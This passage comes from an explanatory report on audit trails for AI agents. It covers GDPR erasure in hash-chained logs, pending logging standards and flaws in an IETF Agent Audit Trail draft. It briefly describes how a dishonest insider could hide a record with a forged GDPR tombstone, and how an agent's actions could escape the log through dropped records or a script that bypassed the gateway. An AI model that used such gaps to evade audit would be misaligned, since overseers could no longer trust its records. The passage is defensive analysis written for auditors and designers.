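Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in some cases require a firm to erase their personal data. Exceptions include data that the firm must keep under EU or national law, or needs for a legal claim. The AI Act's retention rules also make an exception for data protection law. A firm therefore can't assume that either set of rules always prevails, and needs a way to erase part of a log and still be able to verify the rest.

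One method is to delete the contents of a record but keep its hash. In the toy chain of five refunds, the firm could erase the $500 in record 3 and keep the hash, 025. An auditor could no longer recalculate 025, but could still use it to check record 4: 7 × 25 + 15 = 190. The rest of the chain would also verify, and the final hash would still match the outside checkpoint of 370.

This method also lets a dishonest employee hide a record. The firm should therefore add a signed record of each erasure, showing who approved it and why. Auditors can then treat any erased record without such an entry as suspicious.

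A firm can also plan for erasure by storing personal data outside the chain and chaining only a hash of it. The firm can then delete the data without changing the chain. Alternatively, it can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and chain the encrypted version. Destroying every copy of the key makes all encrypted copies of that person's data unreadable, including backups.

A plain hash may not protect the data well enough. If a record contains the hash of a customer's email address and the firm has 10,000 customers, anyone with the customer list can hash all 10,000 addresses in well under a second and find the match, so the hash may still count as personal data. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a *salt*, to the data before hashing, and to delete the salt along with the data so that nobody can test a guess afterwards.

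Keeping only hashes also makes the log much less useful, because an investigator can't search it for emails to outsiders, add up a month's refunds, or read an instruction that nobody else kept. A signature on a hash binds the firm to one exact text, but if every copy of that text is gone, nobody can tell what the firm agreed to.

### Standards still in preparation

Standards now in preparation could eventually settle how agents should keep logs. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, and that the European draft standard prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging, was "Under Approval" on 29 September. Once the EU has formally referenced a European standard, a provider that follows it can be presumed to comply with the AI Act. Zhao was unable to read either text, so their effect on lossy logs is still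 unclear.

The IETF draft on identity management requires audit records to be tamper-evident. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, so it has more standing than an individual's proposal, but it is a first version and creates no legal duty. Its minimum list of seven fields includes the requested action but not the action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum and pass every integrity check, yet not show an auditor where the agent sent a document.

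### Testing the Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft makes more ambitious claims. It proposes a single log format meant to satisfy the AI Act and several other sets of rules, with optional signatures for non-repudiation. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. Sharif labels it as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for the first version listed no intended status.

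Several of its references to the AI Act are wrong:

| Subject | Draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs for at least six months | Article 12(1), and elsewhere 12(3) | Articles 19(1) and 26(6) |
| Following recognised standards | Article 12(2) | Not in Article 12 |
| Recording each period of use, the database searched, matches, and who verified them | Article 12(1), for all high-risk systems | Article 12(3), only for remote biometric identification |
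| Special rule for financial institutions | Article 12(4) | Article 19(2) for providers |
| Start of the high-risk duties | August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The error in the date is surprising because the draft is from 19 August, and the regulation that changed the date entered into force on 27 July. The draft also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 as a standard on transparency in general. Zhao lists both as unfinished standards on logging, so the draft's claims to satisfy them are weak evidence of compliance.

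Some of the format's features also do not meet the requirements they are paired with. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires a record of the input that led to a match, but the draft offers only a hash of it. Articles 19 and 26(6) also do not distinguish between operational logs and personal data, although the draft argues that the Act requires firms to keep only the logs.

The draft's rules for signing and verifying records conflict, which weakens its claim of non-repudiation. It recommends that a gateway or other independent recorder sign records with its own key, but it instructs verifiers to check every signature against the agent's public key and to treat only records signed with the agent's key as valid. A strict verifier would therefore reject records from a gateway that follows the recommendation. If the gateway uses the agent's key instead, nobody can tell from a signature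 whether the agent or the gateway signed the record.

The draft's worked example, a payment of £500, contains no signatures. Its approval record gives the amount and the policy but not the recipient. The later payment record refers to the approval, so whoever writes the payment record can attach that approval to a different £500 payment. Signing the approval wouldn't prevent this, because the signature would not cover the recipient. The firm would need to include the recipient, or a hash of the full payment request, in the approval.

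The draft also relies on a label to show that a record came before its action. In the example, the record of a sanctions check is labelled "pre_execution" but includes how long the check took, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check finished. The label is therefore only the writer's claim about the order.

The draft sensibly recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. But it uses a separate hash chain for each session of an agent's work, so if someone deletes an entire session, every other chain still verifies. The draft suggests storing each session's final hash in a separate system, which would expose the deletion, but doesn't require it.

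The draft erases a record by replacing it with a *tombstone* that contains the original hash, much like the toy example. The tombstone also keeps the original signature, but no verifier can check it, because the signature covers the record without its signature field and the stored hash covers the record with that field. The draft also does not require a new signature for the erasure. Anyone who can write to the log could therefore copy the original hash from the next record, replace an incriminating entry with a tombstone labeled as a GDPR deletion, and leave a chain that a verifier following the tombstone rule would accept.

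The draft has better advice on who should hold the records. It recommends keeping a second, append-only copy of the log under the control of someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor, and comparing the copies regularly. This would give good evidence that the invented firm hadn't altered its records, but it wouldn't recover the 30 that the firm's queue dropped.

### Which claims the log supports

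The table applies to the invented firm's log of 970 records. We assume that the gateway signed every record and numbered it before it entered the queue, and that the chain matches a checkpoint and a signed count of 1,000 that an outside party received at midnight. The firm has no receipts from other parties.

| Claim | Support from the log | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with access to the gateway's key signed this authorization | Supported | The signature verifies |
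| Nobody has altered the 970 records since midnight | Supported | The chain matches the outside checkpoint |
| At least 30 records are missing | Supported | The numbers have gaps, and the signed count is 1,000 |
| The firm allowed this refund | In part | Someone else may have used the key |
| The payment service paid this refund | In part | The outcome record is only the firm's statement |
| The user approved this refund | In part | The log may identify an account, but not who used it |
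| The decision came before the refund | In part | The firm supplied the order and the times |
| The firm kept its records for six months | In part | An old checkpoint can show that the surviving records are unaltered, but not that the firm kept every record it created |
| An erased record contained a particular text | In part | Someone must still have the text, and any salt, to compare with the hash |
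| The agent did nothing that is missing from the log | Not supported | The queue dropped records, and the script bypassed the gateway |
| Nobody approved a refund that has no approval record | Not supported | The approval may be among the missing records |
| The agent never emailed an outsider | Not supported | An email may have left no surviving record |
| The system meets the AI Act's logging rules | Not supported | Compliance also depends on the system's purpose, which events are relevant, and how long the firm keeps the log |
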